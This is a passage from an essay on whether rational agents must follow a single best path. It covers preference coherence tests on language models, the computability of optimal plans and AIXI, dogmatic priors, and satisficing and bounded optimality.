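The strength of that reason depends on the agent's surroundings. An agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, will sell an apple for $1 and buy it back for $2. But it will also buy one for $1 and sell it for $2. It loses money only if people offer it the trades in the harmful order. Traders in a market look for agents they can exploit this way, but few other situations produce a money pump.

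Becoming coherent also has drawbacks. An agent with gaps in its preferences has to think hard to fill them well, and if it fills them carelessly, it may create a cycle. It would then have replaced preferences that a simple rule can protect with cyclic preferences like Alice's.

### Testing language models

If the coherence argument is right, AI systems will come closer to maximising expected utility as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this on language models. They described 500 outcomes, repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models were more consistent, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. A model that answered by tossing a fair coin would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

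These results are good evidence against frequent cycles but provide little evidence about gaps, because the models had to choose one of the two outcomes. When a model's answer changed with the order of the options, averaging over both orders made it look nearly indifferent. The researchers would have had to improve one option slightly and ask again to find out whether the model was indifferent or had a gap.

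*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, against all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Some of the models had only four to eight billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

| Axiom | What the researchers asked | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same question twice, with the options in reverse order | An undecided answer, or one that changed with the order |
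| Transitivity | All three comparisons among three options, such as lying to save a life, staying silent, or telling a truth that causes a death | Answers that form a cycle or are otherwise intransitive |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 | Switching between the options more than once |
| Independence | A choice between two options, then the same choice with a shared third outcome mixed in | A reversed preference |

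Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. Tak and colleagues conclude that economic studies shouldn't use models that answer immediately, because these often fail basic tests of rationality. Prompting a model to act as if it felt an emotion made it slightly less consistent, and so did altering its internal activity for the same purpose.

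The tests for continuity and independence are weaker than they look. In both, the researchers told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so they were partly testing whether it could follow an instruction and do arithmetic. An agent that refused any risk of ending up with $10 would take the lottery only at 100%, so it would switch exactly once and pass the continuity test even though it violates the axiom. One of the independence questions offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Buchak's cautious agent would take the first option, just as she would take $30 over $20, so this question can't distinguish her from an expected utility maximiser, though the Allais choices would.

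The completeness test has the same problem as forced choice. The model could answer only "A", "B" or "Indifferent", so it had no approved way to report a gap in its preferences.

Some of the models' written reasoning also casts doubt on whether their answers express preferences. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that it couldn't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30. When the prompt told it to pretend to be angry, it did answer "Indifferent". If a sentence in the prompt can change the ranking, we need to know whether the model has one set of preferences or a different set for each role it plays. Two conflicting answers may come from two roles, each consistent on its own.

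## Can the best path be computed?

An agent can have a best path and no practical way to find it. In chess, for example, the rules limit the length of a game, so there are finitely many strategies and a best one exists. But no computer could check them all. We should therefore ask separately whether a best path exists, whether any algorithm can produce it, and whether the algorithm can finish in time.

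### Finding the best plan in time

Suppose an agent chooses one of 10 actions at each of 20 steps. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. If the agent also makes one of two observations after each action, a plan must specify an action for every possible series of observations. Each plan then involves about a million choices, so the number of possible plans has about a million digits.

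A problem can have many possible plans and still be easy to solve. If the agent always knows what state the world is in, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action, it can work backwards. It finds the best last action for each state, uses those results to find the best action one step earlier, and so on. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, it has to evaluate only 100 × 10 × 20 = 20,000 combinations.

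*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* explains that linear programming can solve many problems of this kind in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But this assumes someone has listed every state. A world described by 50 yes-or-no facts has about 10¹⁵ states, so even writing the list would take too long.

Planning is harder when the agent has only partial information. It can't look up the best action for the current state, because it doesn't know the state. Everything it has seen so far may be relevant, and the number of possible histories multiplies with each step. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite a proof that, when the number of steps is limited, deciding whether any plan has an expected value above a given threshold is PSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore at least as hard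 as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. The result holds even if the agent's actions only gather information, as when a doctor orders tests for a disease that isn't changing.

### When no algorithm works for every problem

Some planning questions would be unanswerable even with unlimited time and memory. Leike describes the difficulty of planning as finding a reasonable solution with limited computation, which is true of chess but not of these questions.

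Suppose a robot must reach an exit from a building without being able to see, and each command moves it at random according to known probabilities. Is there a series of commands, of any length, that gives it more than a 90% chance of reaching the exit? *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no algorithm can answer such questions correctly for every planning problem.

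Their proof adapts an earlier result about probabilistic finite automata. These machines read a string of letters, move at random between finitely many states as they read, and accept the string if they finish in certain states. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it accepts some string with a probability above a given threshold. If we treat the letters as commands and acceptance as reaching the exit, each question about a machine becomes a question about a robot. An algorithm that answered all the robot questions would therefore answer all the machine questions, which is impossible.

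A computer can still find a good plan if there is one. It can try every plan with one command, then every plan with two, and so on, calculating each plan's chance of success. If some plan beats 90%, the search eventually finds it. If no plan does, the search runs forever without ever showing that no such plan exists.

Someone may well find a proof that answers the question for one robot in one building, but no single method works for every building.

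Madani and colleagues extend the result to agents that act forever with partial information, whether or not they discount future rewards. In their 1999 abstract, they claim that approximating the answer is undecidable too, but in their 2003 article, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, they limit this claim to agents that don't discount. With discounting and bounded rewards, an algorithm can approximate the answer because everything after a certain step is negligible. It can compare the finitely many plans up to that step, and use more steps for greater precision. But if the best plan's value exactly equals the threshold, no level of precision will show whether it is equal or slightly higher.

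### How computability guarantees a best path

Computability also affects whether a best path exists. Suppose an agent cares about the whole infinite history of its actions and observations. Demski explains in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that for such a utility function to be computable, some program must read the history, accept any margin of error ε, print a number within ε of the history's utility, and halt.

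A program that computes the utility to within ε halts after reading only finitely many steps of the history. Later steps can't change what it prints, so they can't change the utility by more than 2ε. A computable utility function is therefore continuous. Brattka (2016), in *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach*, credits the mathematician Émile Borel with noticing in 1912 that computable functions on the real numbers are continuous, before anyone had precisely defined an algorithm.

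If there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, some number of steps N is enough for every history. Otherwise, for every N, the program would need more than N steps of some history. We could then build an infinite history on which it never halts by choosing, at each step, a continuation after which there is no limit on how many more steps it might need. This is impossible because the program halts on every history.

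Two policies that agree for the first N steps therefore have expected utilities within 2ε of each other, so expected utility is also continuous. Since the set of policies is compact, a best policy exists by the extreme value theorem. Computability makes it unnecessary to assume discounting or bounded utility.

This rules out the utility function for the undiscounted EverBetter Wine, which had no best year to drink it. No program can compute that function, because a program that has read "wait, wait, wait" can't tell whether the owner will drink the wine in a million years, for a utility close to 1, or never, for a utility of 0.

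### A best path that no program can follow

Even when a computable utility function guarantees a best path, there may be no program that follows one. The mathematician Andrzej Grzegorczyk asked whether every computable function on the numbers from 0 to 1 reaches its maximum at a computable point, meaning a number that some program can calculate to any precision. As Brattka recounts, Daniel Lacombe in 1957 and Ernst Specker in 1959 independently proved that some computable functions reach their maximum only at points that are not computable.

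An algorithm can still calculate a function's maximum value by checking it on a fine enough grid, because a computable function can't change much between neighbouring points. The difficulty is finding where the maximum lies.

This difficulty can arise only when there are many ties. *Cheap Non-standard Analysis and Computability* (2018) proves that an isolated maximum point, one with no other maximum point nearby, is computable. To find it, we can divide a small interval around it into ever smaller pieces, calculate the maximum value on each, and discard those that clearly fall short, so that the remaining pieces close in on the point. In Specker's function, every maximum point has others arbitrarily close to it, so this method never settles on one.

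This original game illustrates the same problem for an agent, using a standard diagonal argument. All computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step n, the agent says 0 or 1. If program n, run on input n, halts after t steps and prints the digit the agent said, the agent loses 2^−(n+t). Otherwise it loses nothing at that step. The agent gets no feedback, and its utility is minus its total loss.

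For each n, program n prints 0, prints 1, or does neither. The agent can say 1 in the first case, 0 in the second, and either digit in the third. Some infinite sequence of digits therefore avoids every loss, and it is a best path because no loss can be below zero.

No computable agent can follow such a path. Suppose a program, given n, prints the digit the agent says at step n. This program is on the list, say at number m. At step m, the agent says the digit that program m prints on input m, so it loses 2^−(m+t), where t is the number of steps the program takes to print it. Tossing a fair coin at every step doesn't help, because infinitely many programs print a 0 or 1 when run on their own number, and the coin is certain to match one of them eventually.

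But a computable agent can come as close to zero as we like. It can choose a number k, run the first k programs for k steps each, and avoid any digits they print. At every other step it says 0. It can then lose only in two ways:

- Programs after number k can cost it at most 2^−(k+1) in total, because each takes at least one step.
- Programs up to number k that take more than k steps can cost it less than 2^−(k+1) in total.

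Its loss is therefore less than 2^−k. With k = 20, it runs 20 programs for 20 steps each and loses less than a millionth of a unit. By the same calculation, running the first k programs for k steps gives the loss on any path to within 2^−k, so the utility function is computable.

This game has infinitely many best paths if the agent can follow any infinite sequence of digits, but none if it can follow only computable sequences. Every computable agent loses something, and another can lose less by choosing a larger k, just as a player who must name a number below 100 can always name a better one.

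In other problems, no algorithm can even get close to the best. Brattka describes a construction that Alan Turing anticipated in 1937 and Specker made rigorous in 1949. We can adapt it to an agent that must pick a whole number n. Its utility is the sum of 2^−i over every program i, from 1 to n, that halts within n steps. An algorithm can calculate the utility of any n, and larger numbers are never worse. The least upper bound of these utilities is the sum of 2^−i over all the programs that ever halt, which no algorithm can calculate. If an algorithm could always find an n whose utility is within a chosen ε of this bound, we could use it to calculate the bound. So advice to choose something nearly optimal can be as hard to follow as advice to choose the best.

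### AIXI

In the problems so far, the agent was given a description of its world. AIXI, the ideal learning agent mentioned earlier, has to learn what its world is like while trying to maximise its total discounted reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced this model in 2000.

AIXI starts by considering every environment whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below. It gives each environment ν a positive weight w(ν), usually 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. The weighted average of their predictions is the universal mixture

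ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(observations and rewards | actions).

AIXI is a policy that has the highest expected discounted reward under ξ after every history.

Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 5. Their starting weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 4 to 1. If what the agent just saw had probability 1/2 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other, the ratio falls to 2 to 1. After another such observation, the two are equally likely.

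A best policy exists under ξ because rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and observations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI as the upper bound for a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. According to the paper, the main obstacle is that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

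Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI isn't computable by imagining an environment that gives a reward of 0 at every step while the agent does what AIXI would do. As soon as the agent does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 1 forever. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, and AIXI would give it some positive weight w from the start.

AIXI eventually learns to predict the results of its own policy, so its estimate of its future reward falls towards 0. But everything it sees is what this environment would produce, so the environment's weight never falls below w. Deviating is therefore always worth at least w to AIXI. Once its estimate for carrying on is below w, it should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it was following its best policy.

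*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes another consequence. AIXI has no correct hypothesis about a world that contains other AIXI agents, because such a world is outside AIXI's class of environments.

### How uncomputable is AIXI?

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. We can compare them by what kind of oracle, an imaginary device, a computer would need to solve them. A level-1 oracle can tell whether any ordinary program halts. A level-2 oracle can do the same for programs that use a level-1 oracle, and so on.

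A problem that needs only a level-1 oracle is limit computable. This means an ordinary program can guess an answer and keep revising it until it is right, but may never be able to confirm that it is right. In the digit game, a program could start by guessing 0 for every step and change a guess to 1 whenever it finds that the matching program prints 0. Every guess eventually becomes correct, but the agent has to answer at step n, and the correction may come too late.

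Leike and Hutter work out which oracle is enough for various agents. A level of 0 means that an ordinary computer is enough.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | 1 | 0 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition | 2 | 1 |

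Accepting a near-optimal policy lowers the requirement by one level in every row, because the agent no longer has to determine whether two actions are tied. If two actions have exactly the same value, an agent that calculates the values more and more precisely never finds out whether they are equal or differ by a tiny amount. An agent that tolerates an error of ε can stop calculating and pick whichever looks better.

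The two definitions differ because some of AIXI's hypotheses allow the world to end. The original definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues with no further rewards. An agent that follows the original definition takes the 0.01, so it doesn't maximise expected reward, which AIXI was meant to do. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives and is easier to compute.

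They argue that an ideal agent should be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it and it would be useless as a guide to practical research. The near-optimal version of their revised AIXI meets this standard. But the standard is weak, because although a program can keep improving its answer, the agent has to act at some point and can't tell whether its current answer is any good. *From AGI to ASI* is more optimistic and suggests that, with the right algorithms, more computing power and data will in principle keep raising an agent's score.

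Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, also prove that for any margin we choose, some computable policy scores within that margin of AIXI. The policy uses a finite table of what AIXI would do for the first k steps, and can do anything after that because discounting makes the later rewards negligible. The proof shows that a suitable table exists but doesn't give a way to fill it in. In the digit game, by contrast, we could write the near-optimal player's program.

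### A different prior gives a different best path

AIXI's initial weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, because a world that is simple to describe in one language may be complicated in another. This hardly matters for an agent that only makes predictions, because changing the language changes the number of mistakes it makes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that acts has no similar guarantee.

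For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic" prior. This prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves like the usual mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. With the paper's parameter set to 0.1, this world gets about 91% of the weight and ξ gets the other 9%. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.09, since the agent gets nothing in the first world and at most 1 in ξ. Following the policy is therefore optimal as long as it is worth more than 0.1.

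Experience doesn't correct this, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions while the agent obeys, so it never sees evidence against the threat. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI gets only a third of the digits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

They also construct a prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime under which its actions make no difference to what it expects to receive. Every policy is then optimal, so this agent can't leave its best path.

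We can't avoid choosing a prior by requiring only that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in some, because every policy meets that requirement. Given any policy and a rival, we can find the first history after which they act differently, and describe an environment that produces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the original policy's action and 0 forever for the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in every environment.

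These priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that a language be easy to translate into some reference language doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the reference language. Müller tried to rank languages by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

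A defender of the original claim can correctly reply that a dogmatic AIXI does what is best given its beliefs, and that expected utility theory guarantees no more than that. But this means a utility function alone doesn't determine a best path. Two agents with the same utility function and the same evidence can have completely different best paths, and an agent that leaves the dogmatic agent's best path may do far better in the actual world.

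We could instead judge an agent by whether it eventually does as well as possible in its actual environment. Leike proves that Thompson sampling meets a version of this standard. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, then repeats the process. But such standards compare the agent with the best it can do from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap can meet them easily if its actions no longer affect how well it does. Exploring enough to meet them may also require an agent to do things it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

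### Must a utility function be computable?

If utility functions had to be computable, the wine and the unbounded gambles could no longer rule out a best path, at least for an agent with finitely many actions and observations at each step. A natural argument for this requirement is that an agent has to use its utility function to choose, and it can't use a function that it can't evaluate. It is also hard to see what it would mean for a computable agent to have uncomputable preferences.

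Demski argues against the requirement with a simple example. An agent can press a button on any day. It gets 10 utility if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. As with the wine, no program can compute this function. But the preference is easy to understand, and pressing the button today is an obvious best path.

The agent can find that path without evaluating any infinite history. It needs only an expected utility for each thing it might do next, and it updates these values as time passes. Suppose it thinks there is a 1/4 chance that it will never press the button, a 3/8 chance that it will press it on day 1, a 3/16 chance on day 2, and so on, halving each day.

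| Days without a press | Chance that it ever presses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −1.4 |

All these numbers are easy to calculate. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent presses it immediately.

Demski bases this approach on the work of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who assigned probabilities and values directly to events instead of to complete worlds. An event's value must be the probability-weighted average of the values of the more specific events that make it up. An agent can evaluate "I press the button tomorrow" without being able to evaluate everything that will ever happen.

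A reviewer of Demski's essay objected that expected utilities can be uncomputable too. Suppose someone picks a random program by tossing coins, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can calculate the chance that the machine presses the button by day n if we run the possible programs for n steps. But the chance that it *ever* presses the button is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can calculate to arbitrary precision. The reviewer also doubted that we need uncomputable utility functions when researchers still don't fully understand the computable ones.

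Demski hopes to handle such cases with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims an agent can't yet prove or refute. It requires only that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit the agent's probabilities. He concedes that if delay brings some benefit, an agent using this method might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually press it. The agent would get the worst result even though its beliefs were coherent at every stage.

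The button example shows that an agent can have a sensible goal without being able to compute the utility of every history, so we can't rely on computability to guarantee in general that a best path exists. In the reviewer's example, the agent chooses between a sure utility of q and a ticket worth 1 if the machine ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. The ticket's expected utility is Chaitin's constant, so the ticket is better exactly when that constant is greater than q. If an algorithm could make the right choice for every q, we could use it to calculate the constant by trying 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Chaitin's constant can't be computed, so although one of the two options is better, no algorithm can identify it for every q.

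## Is it irrational to settle for less than the best?

Few everyday choices depend on an uncomputable number, but finding the best option still takes time and effort. Someone selling a house could always wait for another offer, but most sellers eventually accept one without believing it is the best they could get.

### When to stop looking

Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and seeing each one costs the seller 0.02. If the best offer so far is r, the next one beats it with probability 1 − r, and by (1 − r)/2 on average. One more look therefore has an expected gain of (1 − r)²/2. The gain equals the cost when

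(1 − r)²/2 = 0.02,

which gives 1 − r = 0.2 and r = 0.8. Below 0.8 another look is worth its cost, and above 0.8 it isn't. Thinking several looks ahead doesn't change this. The best offer so far can only rise, so if one more look isn't worth paying for now, it won't be worth paying for later either.

The seller should therefore take the first offer above 0.8. We can check this against other thresholds.

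| Threshold | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Average cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

A seller who accepts 0.81 is maximising expected gain net of cost, even though the seller knows that better offers exist and that the next look has a 19% chance of finding one. An onlooker would see this as settling for less than the best, but it is the person who holds out for 0.99 who is making a mistake. This depends on looking having a cost. If looking were free, a higher threshold would always be better, and the seller would have no best rule, as in the number game.

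### Good enough

To calculate 0.8, the seller had to know how the offers were distributed. Herbert Simon, who coined the term "satisficing" for choosing an option because it is good enough, thought people usually lack such information. Byron's *Introduction* to the collection *Satisficing and Maximizing* (2004) describes the model Simon proposed in 1955, in which the agent rates each outcome as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and picks any action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Jill, the doctor in Jackson's example, could use this rule without knowing any probabilities. If relief and a cure are satisfactory and death isn't, she would pick drug A, because only that drug guarantees a satisfactory outcome.

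What Simon's rule recommends depends heavily on which outcomes the person rates as satisfactory. Byron imagines a racegoer who can keep his $10, bet it on Toodle-oo at 4 to 1 with a 20% chance of winning, or bet it on Beetlebaum at 24 to 1 with a 4% chance. He would be satisfied with winning over $100, or with losing his $10, because he would at least have had a chance of winning. He wouldn't be satisfied with breaking even or with Toodle-oo's smaller payout, so Simon's rule tells him to back Beetlebaum. Byron calculates that a maximiser who gets no fun from betting would keep the money, but this calculation values keeping the $10 at 10 and losing it at −10, when losing it should be valued at 0. If we count only the money the racegoer ends up with, all three options have an expected value of $10. A maximiser would therefore be indifferent, and the satisficer has a definite answer only because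 he rates a loss of $10 above a gain of $40.

An agent can also use satisficing to decide when to stop searching. In *Rationality within Reason* (1992), Schmidtz compares two people walking down a cafeteria line. One takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. The other keeps looking until she has seen everything or decides that looking further isn't worth it. They may end up with the same meal, but the first person needs only a standard for what is good enough, while the second has to estimate the chance of finding something better, how much better it would be, and the cost of looking. For the house seller at the threshold, these are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02.

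Schmidtz thinks a standard like this is rational when it serves a larger aim. People who want their lives as a whole to go well can't spend the effort needed to find the best toothpaste, and working out exactly when to stop comparing brands may take more effort than a better brand is worth. The house example supports him. Any threshold between 0.7 and 0.87 gives a net result within 0.02 of the best one, so perfecting a rough guess in that range would add less to the net result than a single look subtracts from it. He also reports that the philosopher Jay Rosenberg decided to buy the first house with at least 85% of the features on his list. The first house he saw had 85% of them, and he bought it.

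Schmidtz's satisficer settles for less in one part of life to make their life as a whole go better, so this is not a reason to reject maximisation. Whether someone has reason to settle when nothing else is at stake is a separate question.

### Deciding how to decide

If a maximiser should account for the time and effort it spends searching, it should also account for the time and effort it spends thinking. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, starts with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The saver can choose among amounts of money, but also among ways of deliberating about the amount. Finding a good way of deliberating may itself take some thought, so the saver can also choose among ways of finding one, and so on. Each step adds options that the previous description of the problem left out, so there seems to be no level at which the saver can do the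 best thing all things considered.

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) argues that the regress can continue beyond its finite levels, starting from a level that includes all of them. Lipman shows that, continued far enough, the regress generates a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its perceptions. Within that model the agent surely chooses the option it perceives as best, so economists can consistently describe people with limited rationality as optimising.

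This saves maximisation, but with serious drawbacks. As Thorstad explains, models of this kind typically need uncountably many levels, and a person deciding how much to save has nothing like that in mind. The model also requires only that an agent choose the best option it perceives, so it gives us little basis for criticising an agent that overlooks an excellent one.

Thorstad illustrates a related problem with someone booking a hotel for a conference. She wants a room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast, and she takes the first one that meets all four conditions. This method is sensible, but it leads her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for almost $150. She would probably prefer the $100 room if she saw the two side by side. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational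 when deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth.

Simon and most of his followers avoid the paradox by judging the act by the deliberation that produced it. If satisficing was an appropriate way to choose, booking the worse room was rational. Thorstad objects that we need to assess the act and the deliberation separately. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Studies suggest that they are somewhat aware that their quick answer could be wrong, and Thorstad argues that it is too hasty to blame the way they monitor or control their thinking, even though something irrational has clearly happened.

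His alternative is to judge procedures and acts separately. Satisficing can be a rational way to choose a hotel even though booking the worse room is an irrational act. It doesn't follow that the guest was rational to act irrationally, because the two judgments apply to different things, her procedure and her booking. This approach lets us keep expected utility as the standard for acts, so leaving the best path for a worse one is still irrational. But calling it irrational is a much weaker criticism, because she could have avoided such mistakes only by using a procedure that would have left her worse off overall.

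### The best program for a machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian stopped the regress differently in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They asked which program is best for a given machine, rather than which action or deliberation is best. A program is bounded optimal if no other program on that machine achieves higher expected utility in the agent's environment. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so a best one exists.

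Suppose a letter-sorting robot earns a point for each letter it places correctly within a second. Program X reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes two seconds per letter, so it earns nothing. Program Y reads 80% correctly in half a second, so it averages 0.8 points a letter. If these are the only programs that fit on the robot, Y is bounded optimal even though it misplaces a fifth of the letters. The robot doesn't have to decide how long to deliberate, because the comparison between programs takes place outside it.

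Designers usually can't find the exact optimum, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program meets it by doing at least as well as any rival in sufficiently complex environments, provided it gets a machine that is faster by some constant factor. They use this standard to handle unknown deadlines. An agent can run a procedure designed for one second, then one designed for two seconds, then four, and so on. If time runs out after 60 seconds, the last run to have finished is the 16-second one, so the agent has to use its answer. A machine four times as fast would have finished the work of a 60-second run by then. A factor of four is enough for any deadline of at least a second.

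Bounded optimality keeps maximisation but applies it to programs instead of acts. A bounded-optimal agent regularly takes worse actions than it could, but no change to its program would improve its overall result. If leaving the best path means acting worse than the best available program would, these actions don't leave it. The standard applies more naturally to the designer than to the agent, which cannot check that its own program is the best.

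Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer give a standard that an agent can apply from the inside in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and can't work out all the consequences of what it knows. In each decision it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers hypotheses, which are efficient procedures that recommend an option and promise a certain reward. The theory makes two demands:

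- The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if it fails to deliver what it promised.

Suppose each decision offers either a sure 0.15 or a ticket that pays 1 if some remote digit of π is a 7. The digits are fixed, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would know what every ticket is worth, but the agent has no time to calculate them. If no efficient procedure predicts these digits better than chance, the agent learns to value the ticket at about 0.1 and usually takes the 0.15. If some efficient procedure can identify the 7s, its predictions of a reward of 1 will be correct, and the agent has to learn to follow it.

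This theory mostly replaces maximisation, since it never requires the agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility in any particular decision. The agent must sometimes choose options that look worse, to test the hypotheses that recommend them. The requirements concern only the long run, so an agent can meet them even after a million terrible choices, but it can't ignore a reliable source of better advice forever.

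### When the better option is free

In all these cases the agent settles for less because finding or recognising the best option takes time, effort or money. The disagreement is sharper when the agent knows exactly what is available and can take the best option as easily as any other. In an example from *We Are Optimizers*, Moe has five offers for his house, each 20% higher than the one before. All five are open at once, the buyers will keep their word, and he cares only about the price. Could it be rational to take the fourth offer instead of the fifth?

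Slote defended settling for enough even when more is available, in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985) and *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). In one of his examples, someone who isn't hungry turns down a snack they would enjoy because they are fine as they are. Byron explains that Slote compares rationality with morality. Most people think morality requires us to call an ambulance for a stranger but not to risk our lives for one. Slote thinks there may be a similar limit to what rationality requires, so that an agent can decline the best option without being irrational.

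Slote also connects satisficing with the virtue of moderation. Schmidtz replies that moderation concerns how much someone wants, while satisficing concerns how they pursue it. A person who won't be satisfied until they have a million dollars by thirty may be a satisficer, but isn't moderate. Someone who wants only a little can still try to get exactly the amount that suits them best.

The snack is a weak test because turning it down may have benefits of its own. In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum compares two house sales that show the problem. A seller who accepts $150,000 instead of waiting for a better offer seems rational. But if one buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, taking the lower one seems absurd. If being good enough justified the first choice, it would justify the second too. The first choice is presumably rational because the seller avoids the anxiety and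 trouble of waiting.

Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, distinguishes two reasons for taking less than the best, which explains why the two sides often talk past each other. Mary wants as much of some good as she can get but takes less because something else matters to her too, such as keeping a promise. Tucker calls this motivated submaximisation. Suzy takes less because all she ultimately wants is enough. Only Suzy is a satisficer in his sense, and he finds that almost every published defence of satisficing defends Mary's kind of choice instead. He includes Slote's, because Slote's moderate person always has a reason to choose the best and turns it down only because not needing more counts as a reason against taking it.

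Critics object that a better option always gives us a reason to choose it, and that we need a competing reason to turn it down. Suzy has no competing reason. Tucker accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He argues that some reasons can justify a choice without requiring it. Suppose someone can have 9,000,000 units of well-being or 9,000,001. The extra unit would justify taking the larger amount, but it doesn't make taking the smaller amount a mistake if 9,000,000 is already enough for a flourishing life. He says the critics have simply assumed that such reasons don't exist.

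Tucker describes the result as a stalemate and doesn't claim to have shown that they exist. His example is also an easy one, since almost nobody would criticise a person for passing up one unit in nine million. But on his view the size of the difference doesn't matter once the smaller amount is enough, so someone could turn down 90 million units for 9 million with nothing to gain, which is much harder to accept.

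Repeated choices make the difficulty worse. Suppose a seller regards any price above $200,000 as good enough and holds an offer of $300,000. A buyer asks her to accept $299,000 instead, then $298,000, and so on. If she is always allowed to accept a good-enough price in place of a better one, she could permissibly follow the buyer down to $200,000. Like the job hunter, she isn't required to accept less, so she can refuse at any point. But if she likes having more money, it is hard to see what would justify losing $100,000 this way.

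What counts as good enough may also depend on what else is available. Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and substantive values*, distinguishes an absolute threshold from a comparative one, on which an outcome is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best the agent could achieve. A comparative threshold would rule out choosing 9 million over 90 million. It would also prevent the seller from accepting lower and lower prices, as long as she keeps comparing each one with the original $300,000. But a satisficer who adopts this threshold concedes a good deal to the maximiser, because applying it requires knowing roughly what the best option is worth.

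### Was the utility function wrong?

Maximisers reply to all these examples that utility is supposed to count everything the agent cares about. If someone chooses less of it, they say, we must have left something out, and the correct function would give the chosen option the highest number.

Byron describes the general method, which is to ask the satisficer what makes an option good enough and then include the answer in the utility function. *We Are Optimizers* applies it to an example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who was on holiday on the Italian Riviera when she had the chance to go to Rome. She would have been happier in Rome but was content to stay. Suppose seven days remain, a day on the Riviera is worth 10, a day in Rome is worth 12, the journey takes a day and the hassle subtracts 2. Staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70 and going is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, so staying is one of her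 two best options.

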